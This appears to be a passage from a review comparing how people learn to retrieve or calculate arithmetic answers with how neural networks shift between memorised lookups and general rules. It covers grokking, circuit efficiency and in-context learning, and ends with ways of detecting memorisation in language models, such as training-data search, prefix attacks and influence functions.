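Evidence from children gives less support to SCADS's goal sketch. If children have a goal sketch, they should recognise that counting up from the larger number is a correct method even before they use it. Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006), in *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*, interviewed 20 kindergartners and did not find this. They argue that children need a new understanding of addition before they can judge the more advanced method. So SCADS may match the order in which children discover methods but explain that order incorrectly.

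Children can also use a new strategy before they know that they are using it. Siegler describes an experiment with German second graders on problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved quickly by noticing that the fives cancel. Almost 90 percent of the children began to answer too fast to have done the arithmetic while still saying that they had added and subtracted. Their average time fell from 12 seconds on the three preceding problems to less than 3 seconds on the first problem they answered this way.

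In four of the eight weekly sessions, some of the children saw only problems where the shortcut worked, while others saw a mixture. The first group discovered the shortcut earlier and used it more. But in the final session, they were also more likely to use it on problems of the form A + B + B, where it gave the wrong answer. They had had little reason during practice to check whether the shortcut applied.

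### Deciding before an answer arrives

In the 1984 model, people judge an answer after retrieving it. Reder and Ritter, in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing* (1992), argued that people first make a faster judgement based on the question. A *feeling of knowing* is the belief that one can retrieve an answer, and they argued that it comes mostly from how familiar the parts of the question are.

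In the experiment, people practised two-digit problems such as 23 × 27. Half were multiplications, and half used an invented operation called *sharp*, written # but unrelated to Rickard's pound arithmetic. To find 52 # 34, you add the tens digits to get 8, add the units digits to get 6, multiply 8 × 6 × 3 to get 144, and keep the last two digits, 44. As each problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving and calculating. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned far more points than correct calculations.

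People were generally good at predicting whether they could retrieve an answer. But Reder and Ritter also changed the operation in some practised problems, so that someone who knew 23 × 27 might see 23 # 27. People chose retrieval as often for these new problems as for the practised ones, although they had never seen the answers.

Another possible explanation is that a person who sees 23 # 27 might begin to remember the answer to 23 × 27 and take that as a sign of knowing. To rule this out, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, made some problems familiar while giving people few chances to learn the answers. On five of every seven of their appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen a strategy.

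The analysis used data from twenty people. They could retrieve the answers to only 9.6 percent of the problems they had rarely been allowed to answer, compared with 25.9 percent of the others. Yet the more they saw of a rarely answered problem, the more often they chose retrieval. For the same total time spent looking at a problem, whether they had usually been allowed to answer it made no detectable difference to how often they chose retrieval. This is hard to explain if the feeling of knowing comes from a glimpse of some answer, right or wrong.

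Schunn and colleagues modelled the decision as a network of linked nodes for numbers, operations and whole problems. When a problem appears, its two numbers and its operation each send out a fixed amount of activation, divided among all the problems they belong to. The most active problem node then sets the probability of choosing retrieval:

P(retrieve) = Φ((A − T) / σ)

A is the node's activation, including a resting level that rises with practice and fades with time. T is the person's threshold, and σ is the spread of the decision (45 in the simulations). Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50 percent when A equals T.

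Changing the operation matters so little because each operation belonged to eight problems in the experiment, while each number belonged to only two. Each part of a problem sends out 50 units, so if all links are equally strong, each number passes 25 units to the problem node and the operation passes only about 6. Take a practised problem with a resting level of 60 and a person with a threshold of 115. The original problem reaches 116 units, which gives a 51 percent chance of choosing retrieval. With the operation changed, the node still reaches 110 units, and the chance is 46 percent. A new problem that shares only one number and the operation with the practised one reaches 91 units, and the chance is 30 percent.

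The model therefore predicts that people will mistakenly try to remember the answer to a new problem when its conspicuous parts have often appeared together, even if a less conspicuous part makes the old answer wrong. With one threshold fitted to each person, the model accounted for 85 percent of the variation in Reder and Ritter's data. A simpler model, in which each person just chose retrieval more often as the session went on, accounted for 71 percent and could not explain how people reacted when the operation changed.

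A second experiment tested whether the effect survives a night's sleep, and found weaker evidence that it does. On problems practised the same day, a changed operation again fooled people completely. On problems from the day before, how often people had practised each one had only a small effect, which was not statistically significant. It came close to significance only when Schunn and colleagues left out people who almost always chose the same strategy. How often a person had chosen retrieval for a problem on the first day predicted that person's choice on the second, with a correlation of 0.71, but some of that correlation may come from people who favour retrieval on both days.

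Schunn and colleagues take their results as evidence against Logan's race and Siegler's models. If speed and the strength of the answer determine the choice, seeing a problem without answering it should not affect that choice. But their participants had to announce a choice in advance, which people don't normally do. Someone could start retrieving and calculating at the same time and still misjudge which would succeed. Reder found in 1987 that people took as long to answer a question directly as to choose a strategy and then answer. This suggests that the choice is a normal part of answering, but it doesn't rule out other processes during the choice.

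Other experiments separate the feeling of knowing from recall. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn pairs of words. Making the first word of a pair more familiar strengthened people's feeling of knowing the second but didn't improve their recall of it, while having them generate the second word improved only recall. With general knowledge questions, however, seeing either the question or the answer beforehand strengthened the feeling.

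Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They propose that familiarity acts early and that whatever comes to mind acts later, but only if the question was familiar enough to make a person search. On that view, a person could first use Reder's quick judgement to decide whether memory is worth searching, then use Siegler's confidence criterion to decide whether to trust the result. A misleadingly familiar problem could therefore prompt a search that produces an answer the person doesn't trust.

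### Weighing speed against error

Retrieval saves time, but it can bring back the wrong answer, particularly if similar problems have different answers. In one experiment, sixteen younger and sixteen older adults practised 24 alphabet-arithmetic equations 96 times each. Half of each age group had true equations that all began with different letters. The other half had equations that shared first letters, which made them easier to confuse.

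The younger adults' response times showed the pattern that Rickard's mixture predicts for a switch to memory in 42 of 48 sets for the distinct equations, but in only 20 of 48 for the confusable ones. The older adults made fewer errors overall and rarely switched. Their response times showed the pattern in 7 sets for the distinct equations and 5 for the confusable ones.

People who switched from counting to remembering did so somewhat later for confusable equations, but still in the first half of training, and there was no sign that more switches would follow. If these equations merely took longer to memorise, the switches should eventually have become just as common as for other equations. This suggests that many people preferred to go on counting rather than risk confusing the answers. Some of the confusable equations may also never have become memorable enough to give people a real choice.

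*Rational strategy selection* makes this trade-off explicit. On this account, people learn to predict from the features of a problem how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take, and they choose the one with the best expected result. In a simple version, the value of a strategy is

V = p × R − c × t

where p is the chance of a correct answer, R is the reward for one, t is the time the strategy takes and c is the cost of each second.

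In Schunn and colleagues' first experiment, a correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5. People calculated correctly about 90 percent of the time, so calculation was worth 4.5 points on average. Ignoring time, it made sense to try memory whenever the chance of success was above 9 percent. If both strategies had earned 5 points and people had lost 0.3 points per second, calculation, which took about 7.5 seconds, would have been worth 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25 points. Retrieval within 1.4 seconds would have been worth 5p − 0.42, where p is the chance of success. That is better only if p is above 53 percent, so the same person with the same memories should have been much more cautious about trying retrieval.

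A false feeling of knowing therefore had little consequence in these experiments, and people might resist it more when mistakes matter. But it could still come from a sensible way of choosing. People sense familiarity almost at once, and in ordinary life they have usually already met the answer to a familiar question. Familiarity becomes a poor guide when someone recombines familiar parts into a question with a different answer.

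People also have to think of a strategy before they can consider using it. Xie and Moss point out in *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* that theories of strategy selection often leave out how a person represents the task, which affects the strategies they think of.

### A small network that counts on its fingers

Shrager returned to the 1984 model in *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025), which rebuilds it as a small neural network that learns both to count and to add. The network can recall a sum directly or work it out by simulated finger counting, which depends on the counting it has learned. When the network has low confidence in the next number in a count, a simulated parent supplies that number.

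For its confidence, the model uses the *entropy* of its output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In the example above, the peaked distribution for 2 + 2 has an entropy of 0.9 bits, and the flat one for 4 + 3 has 2.2 bits. High entropy means low confidence, and the network counts when its confidence falls below a threshold. It then trains on the answer it gets by counting. This confidence criterion differs slightly from the original, which applies to the strength of one retrieved answer rather than to the whole distribution.

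The network reproduced the rise and fall of finger counting. Its accuracy at addition stayed flat at first, then rose quickly as it came to rely on counting. Later, recall improved and counting gradually fell to zero. Early in training, it often answered 3 + 4 with 3 or 4, with 5 (the next number in the counting sequence), or with a miscount such as 6 or 8. By the end, it put almost all its probability on 7. If addition training began before the network could count well, the two skills interfered with each other for a while because counting, its backup strategy, was still unreliable.

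These results cover only the numbers from 1 to 5, which make 25 ordered additions. The network could memorise all of them, so its near-perfect accuracy is not evidence that it could add larger numbers. It also does not yet choose among the wider range of strategies in Siegler's later models or discover new ones. Rahman and Shrager leave both for future versions.

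## When does training produce a lookup and when a general rule?

Rahman and Shrager's finger-counting network began with a procedure and ended with 25 memorised sums. Small transformers sometimes change in the other direction. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained them on arithmetic tables with some answers missing. The networks memorised the answers they saw, kept getting the missing ones wrong for a very long time, and then learned to fill them in.

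The tables used *modular* arithmetic, which wraps around like a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers from 0 to 96 and then starts again at 0. The networks received each number as a separate symbol with no digits, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of its training answers right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it was still doing little better than guessing at 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this late jump *grokking*.

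The delay depended heavily on how much of the table a network saw. In a task about reordering five objects, where the network saw 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the training data made the delay 40 to 50 percent longer. With much more data, accuracy on the training answers and on the missing ones rose more or less together. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised the training answers, even with 95 percent of the table, though they might have done better with more training.

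### Adding by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what rule such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

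cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one unit. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network needs more than one angle because wrong answers close to the right one also score well. On the clock, 3 o'clock is one hour from the right answer, so it scores cos(30°), or 0.87. If the network also uses a second circle on which each hour is 150 degrees, 3 o'clock scores −0.87 there, for a total of 0, while the right answer totals 2. With 113 numbers and a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but the network used five circles.

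Nanda and colleagues checked this by ablation. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to these circles reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. They then tracked the rule during training by measuring how the network performed with only those five frequencies and without them. Both measures changed smoothly well before the jump in accuracy on new pairs. The network first memorised the training answers, then built the rule alongside them, and finally lost the stored answers. The jump came only in this last phase, so a test on new pairs would have detected the rule long after it formed.

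Other networks don't necessarily learn this exact circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. But similar periodic features appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that had grokked addition with pictures of numbers.

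### Why a rule can cost less than a table

Training can keep changing a network that already gets every training answer right, because it rewards confidence as well as correctness. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from this fact. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right answer scores 5 points above each of 112 wrong ones, it gets a probability of 57 percent. If it scores 10 points above them, it gets 99.5 percent. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the *loss*, the number that training is designed to reduce, is lower in the second.

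Larger logits generally need larger weights, and many training methods penalise those. This penalty is *weight decay*:

total loss = loss on the training data + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The square root of the sum is the *weight norm*. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small norm. If a network contains a lookup circuit and a rule circuit, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

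A lookup circuit has to store something for every new example. A rule circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so its cost stays the same. Suppose that a lead of 10 points on every training answer costs a lookup 2 units of squared weight per example, and costs a rule 3,000 units in all:

| Training examples | Cost of the lookup | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
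| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,800 | 7,600 | 3,000 |

In this example, the *critical dataset size*, above which the rule incurs a smaller penalty than the lookup, is 1,500. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same.

If the rule is more efficient than the lookup, that explains why the network ends up with the rule, but not why it takes so long to generalise. The delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits, one for the lookup and one for the rule. There was no delay when both circuits grew equally fast, and the simulated network never generalised when the rule was the less efficient of the two.

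One experiment measured efficiency in real networks by training some on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that almost all of the output came from the circular rule. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the amount of data in the memorising networks and stayed level in the others. Results varied a lot between runs, and some of the memorising networks were more efficient than those using the rule.

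The theory also predicted that a network that has already grokked would lose the rule if training continued on a small enough part of the same data. Nobody had reported this effect before Varma and colleagues found it and called it *ungrokking*. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero once the remaining data was below a fairly sharp threshold, even though none of that data contradicted the rule. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the final accuracy. Fine-tuning might weaken a rule in the same way, although these networks were tiny and had only one task.

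Near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of lookup and general rule. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly rose late in training to middling accuracy and finished there, and one stopped at 83 percent. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes before generalising fully. The critical size also depends on a network's history. A network trained from scratch reached about 70 percent with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked kept that level with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

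A larger gap in the account is that the best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that something else in ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay, but they did not test the suggestion. Their account also assumes that there is nothing between the lookup and the rule. A language model can learn many heuristics of intermediate efficiency, and might then improve gradually instead of in one jump. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

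### Which does the network learn first?

If training goes on long enough, efficiency determines whether a network ends up with a lookup or a general rule. Whether it memorises along the way depends on how fast it can learn each. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately in small transformers learning modular division. For each network size, they recorded how long a network took to generalise from half the table and how long one took to memorise an equal number of random answers.

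A network big enough to memorise its training data may still generalise without grokking. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half the division table modulo 113 has 6,328 entries, and memorising each one takes about 6.8 bits, so storing them all takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 weights. Networks well above the size needed to store their data generalised at once, with no period of memorising first.

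Larger networks learned both the rule and the random answers faster, but their speed at memorising increased more steeply. Over the range tested, the time to memorise was roughly

T = 12 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data fills. Data that fills half the capacity takes about 3,100 passes, and data that fills a tenth takes about 37. Above a certain size, a network therefore memorises before it can find the rule, and only then does it grok.

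Across ten versions of the task, the network size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. Grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted, perhaps because networks also do some memorising while they learn the rule. The fitted curves implied that beyond a modulus of about 168, networks would always learn the rule first and none would grok reliably. Reliable grokking still occurred in five cases between 173 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. Grokking therefore happens only with some combinations of network and dataset, and a network can also learn the rule without first memorising the training data.

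### Recalling a known task or working out a new one

Networks also learn either to recall or to compute when they have to infer a task from the prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences made from ten possible symbols. They generated each sequence from a *Markov chain*, a table of how likely each symbol is to come next given the current one. The training data came from K different chains, each a distinct task.

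A network can predict the next symbol by recognising which of the K training chains it is seeing and recalling that chain's probabilities from its weights. It can also estimate the probabilities by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence. If the current symbol is C, and F came after three of the four earlier Cs, counting gives F a 75 percent chance. Recall can predict well from a shorter sequence, but it fails on chains that were not in the training data, while counting works on any chain. Recall here is retrieval in a looser sense than remembering 7 × 8, because the network applies the probabilities it recalls to a sequence it has never seen.

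All the networks began by predicting from how common each symbol was overall. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then moved to recall, while those trained on more suddenly learned to count which symbols follow which. Up to about 7,000 chains, recall replaced counting after enough further training. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect networks to keep counting indefinitely. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how long the switch to recall takes, and a second method gives about 5,000.

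The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. More chains take longer to memorise, while learning to count takes about the same time for any number of chains. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity. At 94 chains, some networks learned to count early and others had not learned to by the end of training, though they differed only in their random starting weights.

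The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised task into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. Capacity therefore explains whether a network can switch to recall after first learning another strategy because of speed.

Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits. For counting, attention in the first layer copies each symbol into the position after it. Attention in the second layer then finds the positions that hold a copy of the current symbol and reads the symbols that originally appeared there. This circuit is an *induction head*, which researchers had already found in large language models. For recall, the second layer averages information about all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence into a single list of numbers, the *task vector*, and an MLP block turns this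 into a prediction. When the researchers replaced the task vector from one chain with the vector from another, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the other chain.

However, the wiring alone doesn't determine the strategy. With a large enough task vector and enough chains in training, the simplified recall circuit also learned to handle new chains. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model was recalling a known task.

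*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) explains the same changes as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Suppose that storing each chain takes 500 bits, and that recall saves 0.01 bits per training symbol compared with counting. With 100 chains, recall needs 5 million symbols to save the 50,000 bits that storage takes. With 1,000 chains, it needs at least 50 million symbols, and probably more, because the saving per symbol shrinks as the chains become harder to tell apart. Counting therefore comes before recall, and lasts longer when there are more chains.

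Learning one strategy can also speed up the learning of another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that first learned to copy an image's label from an example in the prompt. A hybrid strategy that developed more slowly later replaced copying. It recalled the label from the weights but still depended on the label being in the prompt. The two strategies shared parts of their circuits, and copying could not have appeared so quickly without the hybrid developing at the same time. In an earlier experiment that Varma and colleagues cite, learning from the prompt faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Varma and colleagues suggest that learning from the prompt is the more efficient strategy when there is enough data.

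### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Modular addition has no exceptions, so a network that has learned the rule can lose everything it memorised and still answer correctly. Farné and colleagues designed the Rules-and-Facts model for the more common case in which a learner needs both a rule and memorised facts. Each input is a list of d random numbers. The rule multiplies them by a hidden set of weights, adds up the results, and labels the input +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. The facts are a fraction ε of the training examples, whose labels are set by coin flip instead.

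Farné and colleagues score the learner in two ways. *Memorization error* is the share of the facts that it gets wrong when tested on them again. *Generalization error* is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the rule. Suppose 100 of the training examples are facts. A learner that had learned only the rule would get about 50 of them right by chance, so its memorization error would be about 50 percent and its generalization error zero. A lookup table that gave random answers on new inputs would have a memorization error of zero and a generalization error of about 50 percent.

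A simple linear learner, which has the same form as the rule, can't get both errors low. *Kernel* methods can do better. They compare a new input x with every training example:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on example i, and K, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. For the purposes of the model, it is enough to consider kernels of the form

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs. An input has an overlap of 1 with itself. Two unrelated inputs of 10,000 numbers typically have an overlap of about 0.01 in size, and squaring that gives 0.0001. The first term therefore lets each example influence the answers to many others, which is how the learner picks up the rule. The second is close to zero except when an input meets its own stored copy, so it works almost like a private slot for each label.

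*Regularization* is a penalty on large weights, like weight decay, and λ is its strength. With almost no penalty, any kernel with some private storage remembers all the facts. A larger penalty can make the learner better at the rule but worse at the facts. For a learner trained on squared error, the penalty that gives the lowest generalization error is

λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. If a tenth of the labels are facts and μ₁² is 1, the best penalty is 0.94 − μ⋆². A kernel with μ⋆² = 0.5 needs a penalty of 0.44 and forgets some of the facts. One with μ⋆² = 2 needs no penalty and remembers them all, but it learns the rule less well. At μ⋆² = 0.94, the learner remembers every fact and also learns the rule as well as any kernel of this kind can.

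Storing facts may still make these learners slower to learn the rule. Once they have a large amount of data, a hundred times more cuts their generalization error about tenfold, while an ideal learner that only had to find the rule would cut it a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network could learn the rule at the faster rate and also remember the facts.

They also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs while memorising random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. With fixed, random features, the network mislabelled many of the cars at the setting that was best for cats and dogs. With features learned by a four-layer network, it still got every car right at the best setting. But this test is easier than the mathematical model in one respect. Cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the network could keep the exceptions apart from the rule, whereas the facts in the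 model look like all the other inputs.

### Why rare cases need memorising

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) showed that memorising can be necessary even for doing well on new inputs. Suppose that 1,000 rare species each make up one in 10,000 of all animal photos. A training set of 10,000 photos will contain about 368 of these species exactly once, and those species will account for about 3.7 percent of future photos. One example of a species isn't enough to distinguish a correct label from a mistake. If the network ignores such examples to avoid learning mistakes, it will probably get most of that 3.7 percent wrong. If it stores them, it will also store some errors, but it will have an example to compare with later photos of the same species.

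Whether a network can retain what is rare in its training data depends partly on its size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a simple network that learns several tasks and has room for a fixed number of features. The best solution keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature matters to it. Suppose one task makes up 92 percent of the data and another 8 percent, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first three features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.08. The network therefore needs room for at least four features to keep any from the rare task, however long it trains.

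In one set of experiments, small networks learned a little of a rare task each time they saw it, then lost it while training on common ones, while larger networks kept it until the task next appeared. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, where only the larger ones learned new tasks that were both rare and complex. This applies to rules as well as facts, so a small model may fail to learn a rule simply because the rule rarely appears in its training data.

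### Which way do learners change?

| Learner | Usual change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People practising the same problems | Procedure to memory | Time per answer |
| Networks that grok | Memory to rule | Weight norm |
| Networks trained on a few wrong labels | Rule to memory | Remaining training loss |

Whether a network moves from memorising to a general rule or the reverse seems to depend mainly on whether memorising fits the training data better than the rule does. In modular addition, both can fit the data perfectly, so the network ends up using the more efficient circuit. The rule can never fit wrong labels, however. In the label-noise experiments of Du and colleagues, networks learned the rule first and memorised the exceptions later, which removed the remaining loss.

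Memorising can reduce the training loss even when no labels are wrong. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar that allows 2 million strings. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in its training data, needs 20.9 bits to encode each string. If the training data held an eighth of the allowed strings, a model that had also learned which eighth could encode each training string in 3 fewer bits. Using fewer than 20.9 bits per training string on average is therefore a sign of memorising.

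At first, all the models improved as much on new strings as on training strings, so they were learning the grammar. The smallest model's loss stayed close to 20.9 bits for a million training steps. The largest model's loss fell below that on the training strings, but the model became much worse at predicting new grammatical strings. Gibson and colleagues' networks also shifted from a general rule towards recall when they were trained on between 94 and 7,000 chains, because recalling a known chain predicts better than counting. Grokking happens on tasks where a lookup fits the training data no better than a rule does, so it is a poor guide to what long training does in general.

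People move towards memory for a different reason. In Logan's instance theory, they come to rely on memory because remembering an answer becomes faster than computing it. A transformer uses the same number of layers per token whether it looks the answer up or computes it, so nothing in these experiments rewarded the faster strategy. Reasoning in a chain of thought takes longer than answering directly, so training that penalised long answers might push a model towards memory for a reason more like the human one.

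The people and the networks also started with different knowledge. Logan's participants already knew how to count through the alphabet, and they had worked out most of the answers they memorised themselves. The networks began with random weights and had to discover a rule from supplied answers. Anderson's students, who memorised examples before they learned the rule behind them, were closer to a network that groks. But they learned the rule from eight examples, with help from instructions and from what they already knew about days and times.

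People also seem to lose less ability than networks do when they change strategy. Anderson's students who had practised only repeated questions were slower on new ones but still got about 90 percent of them right. A network that ungroks on a small set of repeated examples can fall to almost zero accuracy on everything else. Weight decay keeps shrinking any weights that aren't needed to fit the current training data, and human memory evidently doesn't erase an unused procedure so thoroughly.

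## How can one tell which strategy a network is using?

Researchers can tell when a small network has memorised its answers because they chose the training data and know the rule that generated it. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens, its developers often keep that data secret, and nobody knows in advance which rules the model will learn. Researchers can investigate how it reached a particular answer by searching the training data, studying the weights, or measuring how much computation the model does before it responds.

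### Searching the training data

The simplest check is to search the model's training data for its output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds exact matches between a model's response and the trillions of tokens it was trained on, in about 4.5 seconds on average. The system covers the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data.

If a model's output matches text in its training data, the model could have memorised that text, but it could also have worked out something like "7 − 4 = 3" for itself. The absence of a match is inconclusive too. Gan and colleagues describe work in which models pieced a passage together from several near-duplicates instead of copying one source. With computer code, renaming the variables breaks a copied passage into short fragments that many other files share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*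 (2026) found that OLMoTrace was much worse at identifying the true source of passages with renamed variables, when they were longer than 15 tokens, than a method that compares code by its overall fingerprint.

How much a model seems to have memorised also depends on how one asks. The standard test for verbatim memorization, in which a model has to continue the opening of a training document, is called a *prefix attack*. One common rule counts a passage as memorised if the model reproduces at least 32 tokens from a prefix of at most 32. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared prefix attacks with ordinary prompts on three models, including OLMo 3 32B, and checked every output against the model's own training corpus. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the longest stretch of training text in an output averaged 13 to 18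 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 under attack. They summarise the comparison as

propensity = p / (p + c)

where p is the amount a model reproduces without an attack and c is the amount it reproduces under one. A score above 0.5 means that the attack understates what the model does unprompted. With no prompt at all, OLMo 3 scored 0.025 on a measure of near-exact copying, against 0.009 under attack, which gives a propensity of 0.74. Most of the text that models copied without a prompt was boilerplate such as software licences, which the training data repeats many times.

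One measure of memorisation doesn't require access to the training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes, of a kind a person would ignore, to programming questions, and scored a model's sensitivity by its sharpest drop in performance as the changes grew. Many researchers suspect that Defects4J, a collection of software bugs, has leaked into training data, but models' sensitivity scores on it were only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues point out that a high score may mean either that the model memorised the question or that it never learned the skill properly.

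A stronger test is to remove text from the training data and train the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small models trained on Wikipedia. They took facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences, then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names. For less common names, they also removed sentences that contained only one of the two. The original model picked the right answer from a list under three different wordings for about 660 of the 3,221 facts. The retrained model missed only 261 of those.

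The model could still answer about 60 percent of the questions it had previously got right, apparently without having read a sentence that stated the fact. The filter probably missed some statements of these facts, and the model may have guessed other answers from what it had learned about similar places and people. So a correct answer to a factual question may not be retrieval in the strict sense.

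### Tracing an answer to influential documents

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. *Influence functions* estimate what the retraining would show:

influence of document z on answer q = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g, the *gradient*, lists how much the loss on a piece of text would change if each weight changed slightly. If the document and the answer have similar gradients, training on the document also made the answer more likely. H measures how tightly the training data holds each weight in place. Suppose two documents push equally hard on different weights, and both weights matter equally to the answer. If the training data holds the first weight four times as tightly as the second, the first document moves its weight a quarter as far as the second document moves its own, and so has a quarter of the influence.

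Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare how models answer factual and reasoning questions. They ranked 5 million training documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its working. The mathematical questions asked for the value of an expression like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or x in a simple equation.

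For 55 percent of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that gave the answer. The larger model's figure was 30 percent, perhaps because its questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but did not rank among the 500, so the low figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

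Many of the influential documents for the mathematical questions showed how to solve that kind of problem. A formula or code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, as expected if the model had learned a procedure from it. Documents that helped with one factual question mostly had no effect on others. Since questions of the same type also look alike, Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with similarly worded questions that required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They accept that the layout of the written steps explains part of the correlation.

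Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models might instead retrieve their working from rare documents outside the sample, which covers only a small part of the training data. They think this unlikely for such elementary arithmetic, and they are probably right. However, so many documents contain 3 × 7 = 21 that removing any one of them would hardly matter. Influence functions could therefore fail to identify any influential document even if the model had memorised the product. Sindlinger and colleagues list this insensitivity to groups of documents among the known weaknesses of influence functions.

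Their retraining experiment also directly tests influence functions. They took the facts that the model lost when they removed the relevant sentences, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. For the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86 percent of the top ten showed the right construction. These models were far smaller than Cohere's, but the result weakens the argument from missing answers. If influence functions often miss the sentence that states a fact, they could also miss a document that states a sum.

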